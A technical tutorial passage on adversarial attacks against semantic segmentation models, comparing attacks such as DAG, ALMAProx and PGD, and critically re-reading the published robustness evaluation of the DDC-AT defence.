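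The 99% rule still doesn't determine the mIoU. The 16.7% in the table arises when all 100 surviving pixels belong to the person, whose IoU of 50% is averaged with two zeros. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the same IoU would add only 2.6 points, so in practice the rule usually implies an mIoU close to zero. The usual mIoU can't serve as a rule for a single image, because it pools the pixels of the whole test set. Rony and colleagues prefer a pixel count anyway, because it directly measures how many of the per-pixel constraints the attack has met.

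### One boundary per pixel and one weight for all

DeepFool needs a gradient for every class. On a label map, it would need one for every class at every pixel, or about 4.7 million gradients per iteration for a 473 × 473 image and 21 classes, compared with one for BIM.

Even with those gradients, the nearest boundary belongs to a single pixel, and crossing it may bring the other pixels little closer to theirs. Suppose two pixels both have a margin of 2, and their gradient differences are (3, 4) and (−3, 4). Each pixel is 0.4 away from its own boundary. The shortest change that flips both is (0, 0.5), which differs in direction from the shortest change for either pixel. Taking DeepFool's step for one pixel and then for the other gives a total change of about (0.067, 0.550), with a length of 0.554, or 11% more than necessary. When the gradients conflict more, the second step can undo the first.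 For this reason, Rony and colleagues left DeepFool out when they adapted classification attacks to segmentation.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by averaging the margins over all pixels and treating the average as the margin of a single classifier. But the average can reach zero while many pixels are still classified correctly, so the result depends on the chosen margin and stopping rule. Xu and colleagues report DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner scores for DDC-AT, and readers need to know both choices to interpret them.

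Carlini-Wagner's c is hard to set for a whole map because pixels can need very different values. For one pixel in the linear example, the smallest c that works is 2m / ‖w‖₂², or 0.16 for a margin of 2 and a gradient difference of (3, 4). A pixel with the same margin and a gradient difference of (0.3, 0.4) needs a c of 16. If all pixels share one c, it has to be large enough for the second pixel, which is 100 times what the first needs. The attack can still succeed, but its perturbation is likely to be larger than necessary. Giving each pixel its own c makes a binary search impossible, since whether a value works for one pixel depends on the values for all the others.

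The search is also slow. Rony and colleagues' timings imply that each iteration takes about a third of a second for a DeepLabV3+ on a full-size Cityscapes image. At that speed, 20 rounds of 10,000 iterations would take about 18 hours per image.

The hinge, however, suits segmentation well. Summed over pixels, it has zero gradient at every pixel that is already wrong by at least κ, so the attack works only on the rest. Cross-entropy gives more weight to pixels that are already lost. With two classes, its gradient with respect to a pixel's logits has entries of size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. A lost pixel with p = 0.01 therefore has 99 times the gradient of a pixel still labeled correctly with p = 0.99. The hinge has a smaller drawback: with κ = 0, a flipped pixel can drift back across its boundary, and the attack then has to flip it again. A small positive κ leaves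 some margin against this.

### DAG: adding up steps until the mask is wrong

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, built an attack for dense output from the start. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) gives each pixel a wrong label to aim for by shuffling the classes at random for each image, so that all road pixels might aim for "sky" and all person pixels for "train". It then repeats these steps:

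1. Find the pixels that the model still labels correctly.
2. For those pixels only, add up the gradients that raise the logit of the wrong label and lower that of the correct one.
3. Rescale the sum so that its largest entry is half a grey level, and add it to the image.
4. Stop when no pixel is correct, or after 200 iterations.

Step 1 has the same effect as the hinge. On VOC images, DAG cut the mIoU of an FCN with a VGG backbone from 65.5% to 4.1%. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the values of each perturbation before adding it to the image, mIoU stayed at 65.5%, so the damage comes from the arrangement of the changes, not their size.

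DAG is fast because it stops once enough pixels are wrong, but it never shrinks the perturbation it has accumulated by then. Rony and colleagues reran it with the 99% rule, which the published DAG code also uses, and with step sizes of 0.003 and 0.001 on the 0–1 scale (0.77 and 0.26 grey levels). On Cityscapes, the best attack in their comparison often needed a total perturbation of less than 0.26 grey levels, which a single DAG step exceeded even at the smaller step size.

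### PDPGD and ALMAProx: a weight for each pixel

PDPGD, which Matyasko and Chau designed for classifiers, adjusts the balance between distance and misclassification during the attack, so it needs no outer search over c. Rony and colleagues adapted it to segmentation by giving every pixel its own weight. The pixel weights and the weight of the norm always add up to 1, so raising the weight of some pixels reduces the influence of the others. Because of this, the weights oscillated when they tried to leave out the hardest pixels during the run, and PDPGD did better with all labelled pixels included.

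ALMAProx, their own attack, also weights pixels individually but doesn't tie the weights together. It states one constraint per pixel, that the logit margin must fall below zero. Before use it divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which makes the value independent of the scale of the model's outputs. Each of its 500 iterations then does the following:

1. It leaves out unlabelled pixels and those whose constraints are furthest from being met. The share it leaves out grows from nothing at the start to 1% at the end, to match the 99% rule.
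2. It computes a penalty for each remaining pixel, using that pixel's own weight. The weight grows while the pixel keeps its correct label and shrinks once the label is wrong. (Optimisation textbooks call this an augmented Lagrangian method.)
3. It multiplies all constraints by a common factor, which rises when fewer than 99% of pixels are wrong and falls otherwise.
4. It takes a gradient step that lowers the sum of the penalties.
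5. It trims the perturbation with a proximal step.

The per-pixel weights do the job of Carlini and Wagner's c, and a single run finds them all. The proximal step replaces the gradient of the L-infinity norm, which acts on only one value at a time. It looks for the perturbation p that best balances closeness to the current δ against a small norm:

minimise ½‖p − δ‖₂² + λ‖p‖∞

The solution reduces every change larger than a ceiling β to β and leaves the smaller ones unchanged. β is set so that the total reduction equals λ. For changes of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 with λ = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.47, because 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, and the result is (0.47, 0.47, 0.10). The two largest changes shrink together, so they can't keep alternating as the largest, as they do under plain gradient descent. ALMAProx finds β with a search of at most 29 quick steps that don't involve the network, and restricts the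 result to valid images at the same time.

### How small the perturbations are

To make fixed-budget attacks comparable with the others, Rony and colleagues ran them inside a 13-step binary search over epsilon and kept the smallest value at which the model misclassified 99% of the pixels. BIM had 20 iterations at each epsilon and PGD had 40. These are the median L-infinity norms for untargeted attacks, in grey levels, with each image on which an attack failed counted as 255.

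| Attack | VOC, ordinary DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, ordinary DeepLabV3+ | VOC, DDC-AT | Cityscapes, DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 146.3 | 255 | – | – |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.1 | 255 | – | – |
| PGD, normalised logit margin | 7.2 | 17.8 | – | – |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| PDPGD | 0.73 | 1.06 | 3.5 | 43.6 |
| ALMAProx | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

PGD with cross-entropy failed on at least half of the Cityscapes images at any perturbation limit, even one that allowed it to replace the entire image. Changing only the loss lowered the median limit needed for success to 17.8. Forty iterations is a short run, but both versions used the same number, so the difference comes from the loss.

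Cross-entropy did much better in targeted attacks, with medians of 0.37 on VOC and 3.5 on Cityscapes for the same models. This is probably because a targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for the target label, and the gradient fades as a pixel approaches that label, so pixels that have reached it contribute little to further updates. The targets were also easier. On VOC, Rony and colleagues used "background" as the target for every pixel, and most pixels were already background. PDPGD did worse in targeted attacks on Cityscapes, where its median rose from about 1 to 14.5, so a ranking of attacks from one setting may not hold in the other.

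The DDC-AT columns are for DeepLabv3 models that Xu and colleagues trained against perturbations of 7.65 grey levels. On the median image, ALMAProx needed only about a tenth of that perturbation to make 99% of the pixels wrong. DAG alone would have suggested that the same models typically withstand anything below 12 grey levels. Still, the DDC-AT medians are two to three times those of the ordinary models, which suggests that the training had some effect. This ratio is rough because the architectures and image sizes differ a little. A score at 8/255 can't show the difference because both kinds of model score close to zero there.

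A median can stay low even when the attack fails on some images. On VOC, ALMAProx's median for DDC-AT is 0.78 but its mean is 2.17, so a small number of images either needed much larger perturbations or were failures, which are counted as 255. A report should give the failure rate separately.

ALMAProx takes about as long as the other 500-iteration attacks. On one A100 graphics card, it took 28 seconds per VOC image and 162 seconds per Cityscapes image to attack the ordinary DeepLabV3+, almost the same as PDPGD. DAG with the larger step took 2 and 20 seconds because it stopped after about 60 iterations on average. The full Cityscapes validation set took about 24 hours with the largest model.

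Many of these perturbations, like the smallest ones found by Arnab and colleagues, would be lost if the image were saved as an 8-bit file. If every change is smaller than half a grey level, as in ALMAProx's median result on the ordinary models, rounding to whole levels restores the clean image exactly. Carlini and Wagner did round their images, and when rounding undid the attack, they restored it by searching nearby whole-number values one pixel at a time.

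### A curve of norms, or a score at a limit

The natural way to report a minimum-norm attack is a curve that plots the share of images on which the attack has not yet succeeded against the perturbation size. A curve further to the right means a more robust model if the attack is fixed, or a weaker attack if the model is fixed. On the ordinary DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, DAG had fooled about 75% of the images at 8 grey levels, while ALMAProx had fooled all of them at 0.55 grey levels. The model's mIoU on the images perturbed by ALMAProx was 2.1%, whereas Arnab and colleagues had reported about 50% at a full grey level for the models they tested.

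A curve covers every norm limit at once, but only for one definition of success. It doesn't show whether 50% of the pixels would already be wrong at half the norm. It is also hard to compare with most published tables, which give mIoU at a given limit.

Halmosi and colleagues convert the result into a score instead. They run ALMAProx, PDPGD and DAG as part of a ten-attack ensemble with a limit of 8/255, and shrink any perturbation that exceeds it:

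δ' = δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖∞)

They then run the model on x + δ' and score the mask as usual. If the perturbation is already within the limit, nothing changes. This is usually the case on weak models, where the conversion loses little. However, the attack leaves some of the budget unused because it minimizes the change needed to get 99% of the pixels wrong. A fixed-budget attack could use the rest of the 8 grey levels on the last 1%, which may include a small object.

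Shrinking is more of a problem on robust models. A minimum-norm attack leaves many pixels only just across their boundaries, so even a slight reduction can return them to the correct label. In the example with two pixels, the smallest perturbation that flips both is (0, 0.5). Under an L2 limit of 0.45 it shrinks to (0, 0.45), and both pixels keep the correct label with a margin of 0.2. An attack designed for that limit would have flipped only one pixel, using a perturbation of L2 norm 0.4. Pixel accuracy under the shrunken perturbation is 100%, although the model's worst-case accuracy at that limit is at most 50%.

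For L-infinity, an evaluator can also clip each colour value of the perturbation to the limit instead of scaling them all down. If the perturbation is (0.47, 0.47, 0.10) and the limit is 0.235, scaling gives (0.235, 0.235, 0.05) and clipping gives (0.235, 0.235, 0.10). Clipping preserves more of the perturbation but changes its direction, so it is worth scoring both and keeping the more damaging one. Neither method can shift the perturbation to different pixels, but a few dozen more PGD steps from the clipped image, at the true limit, could.

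A minimum-norm attack can also fail on a robust model before any rescaling. Rony and colleagues tested ALMAProx on only one defence, DDC-AT, which turned out to be weak. Croce and colleagues later adapted their own attacks to the same kind of success rule and report that these outperformed ALMAProx by a large margin, especially on robust models. A large norm from ALMAProx on a defended model may therefore reflect a failure of the attack, and evaluators should check it against a strong fixed-budget attack.

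The binary search over epsilon that Rony and colleagues used for PGD is one way to run that check. It finds the smallest successful limit to within about 0.03 grey levels. With a 300-iteration attack, its 13 rounds take 3,900 gradient computations per image, nearly eight times as many as ALMAProx. Most evaluators don't need that precision. Five rounds between 0 and 32 grey levels find the limit to within one grey level and take 1,500 gradient computations.

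## A published table read column by column: the 2021 evaluation of DDC-AT

Xu and colleagues published the final version of DDC-AT at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2021, with tables of its scores under BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. A reader who knows how these attacks work can find most of the tables' weak points without running any code.

### How DDC-AT trains a model

The paper compares DDC-AT with standard adversarial training (SAT), which trains an ordinary network on the same half-clean, half-attacked batches. DDC-AT splits the clean pixels between two output branches because Xu and colleagues think it is hard to train a single branch on stable pixels and easily flipped ones at once.

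During training the network has a shared backbone, a main branch, an auxiliary branch and a mask branch that assigns each pixel to one of the other two. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. Attack every image with three BIM steps, using the network as it currently stands.
2. Compare the prediction for each clean image with the prediction for its attacked copy. Clean pixels whose predicted class changes belong to the auxiliary branch. All other clean pixels belong to the main branch, and so does every pixel of the attacked images.
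3. Keep the clean version of the first half of the images and the attacked version of the second half.
4. Update the backbone and the two output branches with cross-entropy, counting each pixel only towards the branch that the mask branch picks for it.
5. Update the backbone and the mask branch so that the picks come closer to the assignments from step 2.

The finished model keeps only the main branch, so it is an ordinary PSPNet or DeepLabv3 with no extra parameters. The auxiliary branch is barely used by the end of training, because hardly any clean pixels still change class under attack. But this shows only that the network has learned to resist the three-step BIM attack used in training. A longer attack may still flip many of the same pixels.

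### The settings and the scores

The limit is 0.03 × 255, or 7.65 grey levels, and the step size is 0.01 × 255, or 2.55, in training and evaluation alike. Xu and colleagues chose this limit because people may notice larger perturbations. They ran BIM with n from 1 to 7 but printed only the scores for 2, 4 and 6. The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner columns use the same L-infinity limit, and the last column is a three-step BIM under an L2 limit with the same two numbers. All the attacks are untargeted. The authors trained each defended model more than once and reported means and standard deviations. These are the mean mIoU scores of PSPNet under white-box attack, in per cent:

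| | Clean | BIM, n = 2 | BIM, n = 4 | BIM, n = 6 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | BIM L2, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, no defence | 76.9 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 40.3 | 3.3 | 15.7 |
| VOC, SAT | 74.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 65.5 | 36.4 |
| VOC, DDC-AT | 76.0 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 | 61.2 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| Cityscapes, no defence | 74.6 | 26.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 35.8 | 13.8 | 22.7 |
| Cityscapes, SAT | 69.0 | 46.7 | 32.9 | 25.8 | 56.0 | 49.1 | 45.8 |
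| Cityscapes, DDC-AT | 71.7 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 28.7 | 57.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 |

The DeepLabv3 results follow much the same pattern. At n = 6, DDC-AT keeps 32.3% on VOC and 29.0% on Cityscapes.

Rony (2023) closely reproduced the clean column in the supplement to the ALMAProx paper. The DDC-AT versions of DeepLabv3 scored 75.2% on VOC and 71.0% on Cityscapes, compared with 75.2% and 71.3% in the original tables. If later attacks give very different scores for these models, the likely cause is the attacks rather than a faulty copy of the model or a different way of computing mIoU.

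DDC-AT lowers PSPNet's clean mIoU by only 0.9 points on VOC and 2.9 on Cityscapes. In image classification, adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy considerably more. The small drop is welcome if the robustness is real, but it is also a reason to test the defended model more rigorously.

### The two-step column

The two-step attack reaches only 5.1 grey levels, so the n = 2 column doesn't test the stated limit of 7.65. On VOC, DDC-AT loses 0.4 points at n = 2 and looks almost immune, but it loses another 27.7 points by n = 4.

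The table has no score for the training attack, n = 3, which falls between these two columns and would help explain the drop. If most of the drop came between two and three steps, when the reach of the attack grows from 5.1 to 7.65, the model may simply be sensitive to the size of the perturbation. If it came between three and four, the model has probably overfitted to the attack it trained on. On Cityscapes the same defence lost 21.5 points to the two-step attack, so the near-immunity on VOC isn't a general property of DDC-AT.

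Xu and colleagues also used the two-step attack to compare DDC-AT with four earlier defences on Cityscapes, two based on multi-task learning and two on teacher and student networks. The comparison includes no other L-infinity BIM setting. With PSPNet, DDC-AT scored 50.2% and the best of the four scored 47.9%, a lead of 2.3 points at an effective limit of 5.1. The paper does not show whether DDC-AT keeps that lead at 7.65.

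### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner with a cap

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-norm attacks, but this evaluation ran them under an L-infinity cap. The paper gives only the norm and the limit for each, not the number of iterations, the rule for success on a label map or how the cap was enforced.

DeepFool left the undefended VOC model with 40.3% mIoU, more than twice the 18.9% that remained after two steps of BIM. This is too little damage to an undefended model for us to learn much from DeepFool about how robust a defended model is. The attack may have stopped at the first changed label, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

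The Carlini-Wagner column is odder. On VOC it was the most damaging attack on the undefended model, leaving 3.3% compared with 5.4% for six-step BIM. On DDC-AT it left 67.4%, only 8.6 points below the clean score and about twice the 33.8% left by six-step BIM. The BIM images lie within the same limit, so more damaging perturbations exist and Carlini-Wagner missed them. This column alone is therefore not enough to conclude that DDC-AT is especially good at resisting Carlini-Wagner.

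One possible explanation is that the attack ran without a cap and its perturbations were then shrunk to fit one, which would weaken them mostly on the defended models. Too few iterations or a badly chosen weight c could produce the same pattern. The pattern is less clear on Cityscapes, where Carlini-Wagner was much weaker than six-step BIM even without a defence (13.8% against 2.1%).

Only the lowest L-infinity score in each row counts for the worst case at this limit. On VOC, that score is 3.3% with no defence, 27.9% with SAT and 33.8% with DDC-AT. Adding columns with higher scores doesn't make a defence stronger, even if they are named after well-known attacks.

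### What the L2 limit could mean

Three L2 steps of length 2.55 produce a perturbation of length 7.65 only if all three point in the same direction. In practice the perturbation is shorter, so the attack in the last column never reaches its limit.

The unit of the limit is a bigger problem. If 7.65 were a plain Euclidean length on the 0–255 scale, the attack would leave the image almost unchanged. Yet it cut the undefended VOC model's score from 76.9% to 15.7% and DDC-AT's from 76.0% to 37.1%. Two L-infinity steps, whose perturbation would normally be hundreds of times longer in L2, left DDC-AT at 75.6%. One extra step can hardly make up for a perturbation that much smaller, so the column almost certainly uses some other measure.

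At least two readings would fit the scores better. If the code applied a limit of 7.65 to images on the 0–1 scale, the perturbation could have a length of about 1,950 grey levels, or 2.4 per value when spread evenly over a 473 × 473 image. If it used the root mean square instead of the sum of squares, the limit would be 7.65 per value. Anyone comparing another model with this column should first check the image scale and the values over which the norm runs in the paper's code, which is in dvlab-research's Robust-Semantic-Segmentation repository.

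Until then, the column is useful only for comparing models within the table, and even there it doesn't distinguish the two defences well. On VOC, DDC-AT leads SAT by 0.7 points, but the standard deviations are 1.8 and 4.1.

### How far DDC-AT is ahead of standard training

DDC-AT has a higher mean than SAT in every column of the table, but the margin is less secure than that suggests. Xu and colleagues write that the best case of SAT on VOC is almost the worst case of DDC-AT at every iteration count, taking one standard deviation either side of the mean. Their example for PSPNet is n = 2, where SAT reaches at most 69.9% and DDC-AT at least 75.1%. At n = 4 and n = 6 the ranges overlap:

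| PSPNet on VOC | SAT, mean plus one standard deviation | DDC-AT, mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 69.9 | 75.1 |
| n = 4 | 47.4 | 45.7 |
| n = 6 | 31.1 | 29.8 |

The clearest separation therefore comes from the attack that can't reach the limit.

On Cityscapes, the ranges don't overlap in any of the three BIM columns. But DDC-AT also scores 2.7 points higher on clean images, and its lead under attack is between 0.9 and 3.5 points. At n = 6, DDC-AT keeps 40% of its clean score and SAT keeps 37%. Under DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the L2 attack, SAT keeps a slightly larger share. Much of DDC-AT's lead on Cityscapes may therefore come from better segmentation in general rather than from robustness.

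The paper's ablation study, which changes the rule for dividing pixels between the branches, shows that the iteration count can change a ranking. One variant, DDC-AT-M, also sends attacked pixels to the auxiliary branch if their predicted class has changed. With DeepLabv3 on VOC, this variant beat the published method at n = 2 (72.0% against 69.9%) and n = 4 (45.1% against 43.6%), but lost at n = 6 (31.4% against 32.3%). Its standard deviations in these columns were between 3.8 and 4.7 points, larger than any of the differences. Xu and colleagues conclude that their division is the best on average. The n = 6 scores support this only weakly because results varied so much between training runs.

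### The transfer tables

In black-box tests, Xu and colleagues attacked each PSPNet with images made on an adversarially trained DeepLabv3, and each DeepLabv3 with images made on an adversarially trained PSPNet. On VOC, PSPNet trained with DDC-AT scored 61.5%, 53.4% and 46.1% on these images at n = 2, 4 and 6. It scored 56.5%, 51.3% and 44.9% with SAT, and 24.0%, 10.6% and 6.0% without a defence.

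At n = 4 and n = 6 the defended models score higher here than under white-box attack, so these results add nothing to what we know about the worst case. The scores may be higher only because the images fit the network that produced them better than they fit the one under test.

At n = 2 the order is reversed. Transferred images brought DDC-AT down to 61.5%, whereas the white-box attack, with exact gradients and the same settings, left it at 75.6%. SAT shows a similar gap (56.5% against 68.1%), and so do both defended versions of DeepLabv3. A white-box attacker could also have used the transferred images, so the two-step white-box attack missed much stronger perturbations that it was allowed to use. Evaluators treat this as a warning sign of gradient masking, in which a defence gives attacks useless gradients while the model remains vulnerable. The white-box attack is stronger again by n =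 4, so the gradients can't be useless throughout, but they seem to give poor directions in the first steps on VOC. The effect is smaller on Cityscapes, and absent there for PSPNet with DDC-AT.

Transfer tests are worth running because they can reveal that a white-box attack is failing. However, a high score on transferred images is no evidence that a model is safe.

### The "lower bound"

The defended models' white-box scores were still falling quickly at the last printed iteration count. Between n = 4 and n = 6 on VOC, DDC-AT lost 14.1 points and SAT lost 16.6, roughly seven to eight points per iteration. The undefended model lost only 2.4 because its score was already low. An attack may therefore need many more iterations to reach its full effect on a defended model than on an undefended one.

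Xu and colleagues also ran longer attacks and report the outcome in one sentence. For all three kinds of training, mean mIoU at n = 10 or 20 differed from the result at n = 6 by no more than 2.5%. Since the score falls as n grows and then converges, they inferred that results at large n "represent the lower bound of each method on adversarial perturbation". They then concluded that SAT is already a reasonable defence. The lower-bound inference concerns BIM under the L-infinity limit, with a fixed step size of 2.55.

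The tables don't include the scores for 10 and 20 iterations. If the 2.5% means percentage points, as percentages of mIoU do elsewhere in the paper, DDC-AT still had at least 31.3% on VOC after 20 iterations. Its curve must then have flattened very suddenly, from a loss of 14.1 points in two iterations to at most 2.5 in the next fourteen. The undefended model had 5.4% at n = 6, so a change of 2.5 points would be nearly half of its remaining score. The same threshold is therefore a much looser test of convergence for that model.

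The 33.8% figure is an upper bound on the model's score under the worst perturbation within 7.65 grey levels, because a different attack could lower it further. It is a lower bound only in the sense that this attack, at these settings, got little further. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) objected that the evaluation had borrowed its settings from image classification, where attacks need fewer iterations. They reported that 100 iterations of their own attack reduced the score of an adversarially trained PSPNet on Cityscapes to nearly zero.

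## Why mIoU stops falling as iterations grow

An attacked model's mIoU usually drops steeply over the first iterations and then levels off. This plateau has at least six possible causes, and only one of them is that the model is robust, so the plateau that Xu and colleagues found for DDC-AT may not be the lower bound on its score that they took it to be. Most of the tests that distinguish these causes need only a second run on a few dozen images.

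### Longer runs on DDC-AT

DDC-AT's plateau disappeared when other researchers ran longer attacks. Gu and colleagues loaded the published DDC-AT weights and attacked them with PGD. They kept the original limit of 0.03 and step size of 0.01, but started from a random point and ran up to 100 iterations. They also trained their own PSPNets adversarially, with three or seven PGD steps. These are the mIoU scores in per cent:

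| PSPNet | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, no defence | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| VOC, DDC-AT | 28.5 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 10.5 |
| VOC, three-step training | 20.0 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| VOC, seven-step training | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 17.0 |
| Cityscapes, no defence | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cityscapes, DDC-AT | 24.4 | 20.9 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| Cityscapes, three-step training | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
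| Cityscapes, seven-step training | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 |

The mIoU on VOC was 33.8% at the sixth iteration, and Xu and colleagues claim that it changed by no more than 2.5% after that. The 19.0% at n = 20 is hard to reconcile with this claim, and a random start alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Which defence scores higher also depends on the iteration count. On VOC, DDC-AT scores 8.4 points higher than three-step training at 10 iterations but 3.4 points lower at 100. On Cityscapes, it scores 4.4 points lower at 10 iterations but 9.0 points higher at 100.

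Plotting mIoU against iterations on a linear axis can make a curve appear to level off when it is still falling steadily with each doubling of n. On Cityscapes, DDC-AT lost 0.35 points per iteration between 10 and 20 iterations but only 0.08 between 40 and 100. Its loss per doubling did not slow, at 3.5 points, then 3.0, then about 3.8. A logarithmic axis, or a table with one column per doubling, makes this clear.

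Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, also concluded that many iterations are essential. They compared 6 and 120 iterations of PGD on six PSPNets for Cityscapes, and every model scored lower at 120. DDC-AT fell the furthest, from 28.7% to 14.3%, close to what Gu and colleagues measured at 100 iterations.

Seven-step training on Cityscapes has the flattest curve of any defended model in the table, losing only 3.2 points over a tenfold increase in n. Even this small loss may not reflect robustness. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation*, suspect that a stronger attack would significantly lower the scores of Gu and colleagues' models, but they could not obtain the models to check.

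### Six causes and their tests

| Cause of the plateau | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The score is near zero | Low mIoU and low pixel accuracy | Look at both scores and at each class |
| The steps overshoot or the limit blocks them | The loss zigzags or stands still | Continue from the best image with a different step size |
| The loss rewards damage to pixels that are already wrong | The loss rises while accuracy stands still | Change only the loss |
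| The attack is stuck in a poor region | Loss and accuracy both stand still | Start from an image attacked under a wider limit |
| The defence masks its gradients | A weaker or less direct attack does more damage | Widen the limit, and attack the model by another route |
| The model is robust at this limit | None of the other tests lowers the score much | Compare attacks that differ in loss and method |

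More than one cause can apply at once. For example, an attack may have both a poor loss and a poor step size, and fixing only one may leave the mIoU curve flat.

### A score with nowhere left to go

The undefended models in Gu and colleagues' table have flat curves because their mIoU was already close to zero after 10 iterations. Such a model is not robust whether its mIoU is 5% or 3%, so there is little reason to run the attack for longer.

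A single-digit mIoU can still be well above the lowest score an attack can reach. In the experiments of Matyasko and colleagues, 300 iterations with cross-entropy left an ordinary PSPNet on VOC at 7.3% mIoU under a perturbation limit of one grey level, while the same number of iterations with a different loss brought it to 0.1%. The plateau at 7.3% therefore had a cause other than reaching the floor, even though the score looked low enough to end the evaluation.

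Pixel accuracy helps here because mIoU can be close to zero while most pixels are still correct, as with a VOC model that labels everything "background". If accuracy is high and mIoU is near zero, the attack has made the model mislabel the objects but not most of the background. The attack can then barely lower mIoU any further, even though many background pixels are still labelled correctly.

### Steps that overshoot

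Ordinary gradient ascent takes smaller steps near a peak because the gradient shrinks. A signed step keeps the same length however small the gradient is, so BIM with a fixed step size can oscillate around a peak without ever reaching it.

Suppose the loss is highest when one colour value rises by exactly 1 grey level, and the step size is 2.55. BIM raises the value by 2.55, which overshoots the peak, then moves it back to where it started and repeats this until the iterations run out. With a quarter of the step size, the increase would alternate between about 0.64 and 1.28 grey levels, much closer to the peak. In a real attack, hundreds of thousands of values can overshoot in the same update.

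Each colour value can change by at most ε, so the permitted perturbations form a box with one dimension per colour value. At each corner of the box, every value has changed by exactly ε. Repeated signed steps tend to push values to the edges. If the gradient at an edge points outwards, clipping cancels the step. If it points inwards, the value steps back and may return at the next update. With a step size of 2ε or more, the value jumps straight to the opposite edge, so the attack can move back and forth between corners.

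An evaluator can tell a blocked attack from a bouncing one by computing how much the loss could still rise within the limit if it were linear around the current image:

gap = ε · Σ |g_i| − Σ g_i δ_i

Here g_i is the gradient for colour value i and δ_i is the change made to that value so far. For example, two values may have changed by +7.65 and −7.65 under a limit of 7.65. If their gradients are 2 and −1, the gap is 22.95 − 22.95 = 0, since both values are already at the edge their gradients point to. If the gradients are 2 and 1, the gap is 22.95 − 7.65 = 15.3, because the second value is at the edge opposite the one its gradient points to.

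Dividing the gap by ε · Σ |g_i| gives a number between 0 and 2 that doesn't depend on the scale of the loss. The formula ignores the 0–255 colour range, which matters only for values near black or white. If the number is close to zero, a different step size is unlikely to help from this image. If it is large but the loss has stopped changing, the steps are probably too long or the gradients too erratic to follow.

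APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced for image classifiers in 2020, chooses the step size from the progress of the loss:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε. Combine three quarters of each new step with a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.
2. Check progress at fixed points in the run. With 300 iterations, the checks come after 66, 123 and 171 iterations, and then at shorter intervals.
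3. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the last check left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since.
4. After halving, go back to the image with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

A 300-iteration run has eight checks, so the step size can shrink from 2ε to ε/128. The attack can cross the whole box in one step early on, and by the end it can change pixel values by a fraction of a grey level.

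Croce and colleagues compared APGD with fixed-step PGD on an adversarially trained VOC model, using 100 iterations of each. With the loss from Gu and colleagues, APGD reduced pixel accuracy to 43.3% at 12/255 and 20.7% at 16/255, compared with 45.8% and 26.2% for PGD. Their results include exceptions at smaller limits, although they describe the improvement as consistent. At 8/255, APGD left a higher mIoU than PGD (41.3% against 39.4%) despite slightly lower accuracy. APGD is a good default mainly because it doesn't require tuning α, and a well-tuned fixed step can come close.

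That tuning should include longer steps as well as shorter ones. Croce's *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation* describes a small search over step sizes for PGD runs of 300 iterations. For a limit of 8/255, the chosen step was 0.005 on the 0–1 scale, or about 1.3 grey levels. The usual starting point of 2.5ε/n would give 0.07 grey levels, about a nineteenth of that. Steps that small can reach the limit, but they leave little room to change direction.

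### A loss that rises on pixels already lost

With cross-entropy, an attack can make steady progress on its loss and none on mIoU, because lost pixels have the largest gradients. For any number of classes, the gradient of a pixel's loss with respect to its logits has one entry of size 1 − p for the true class, where p is that class's predicted probability, and one entry for each wrong class, equal to that class's probability. From this, Croce and colleagues derive bounds on its squared length for K classes:

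K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖∇CE‖₂² ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²

The lower bound applies when the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. The upper bound is looser than it needs to be. The wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p, so their squares can't add up to more than (1 − p)², and the squared length can't exceed 2(1 − p)². Taking square roots gives these values for the 21 classes of VOC:

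| Probability of the true class | Lower bound on the length | Published upper bound | Tighter upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The lower bound is about ten times larger at p = 0.01, where a pixel is certainly wrong, than at p = 0.9, where it is certainly right. If both kinds of pixel responded equally strongly to a colour value, one misclassified pixel would cancel out about ten correct ones with gradients in the opposite direction. The true ratio varies because the network's derivatives also affect the gradient that reaches the image. But BIM keeps only the sign of the total gradient, so where the two groups conflict, the misclassified pixels often determine the direction of the step.

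The loss is also biased toward pixels that are already misclassified. Lowering the correct class's probability p from 0.01 to 0.0001 at such a pixel adds 4.6 to the summed loss and changes no label. A drop from 0.9 to 0.5, where a label can first flip, adds only 0.59.

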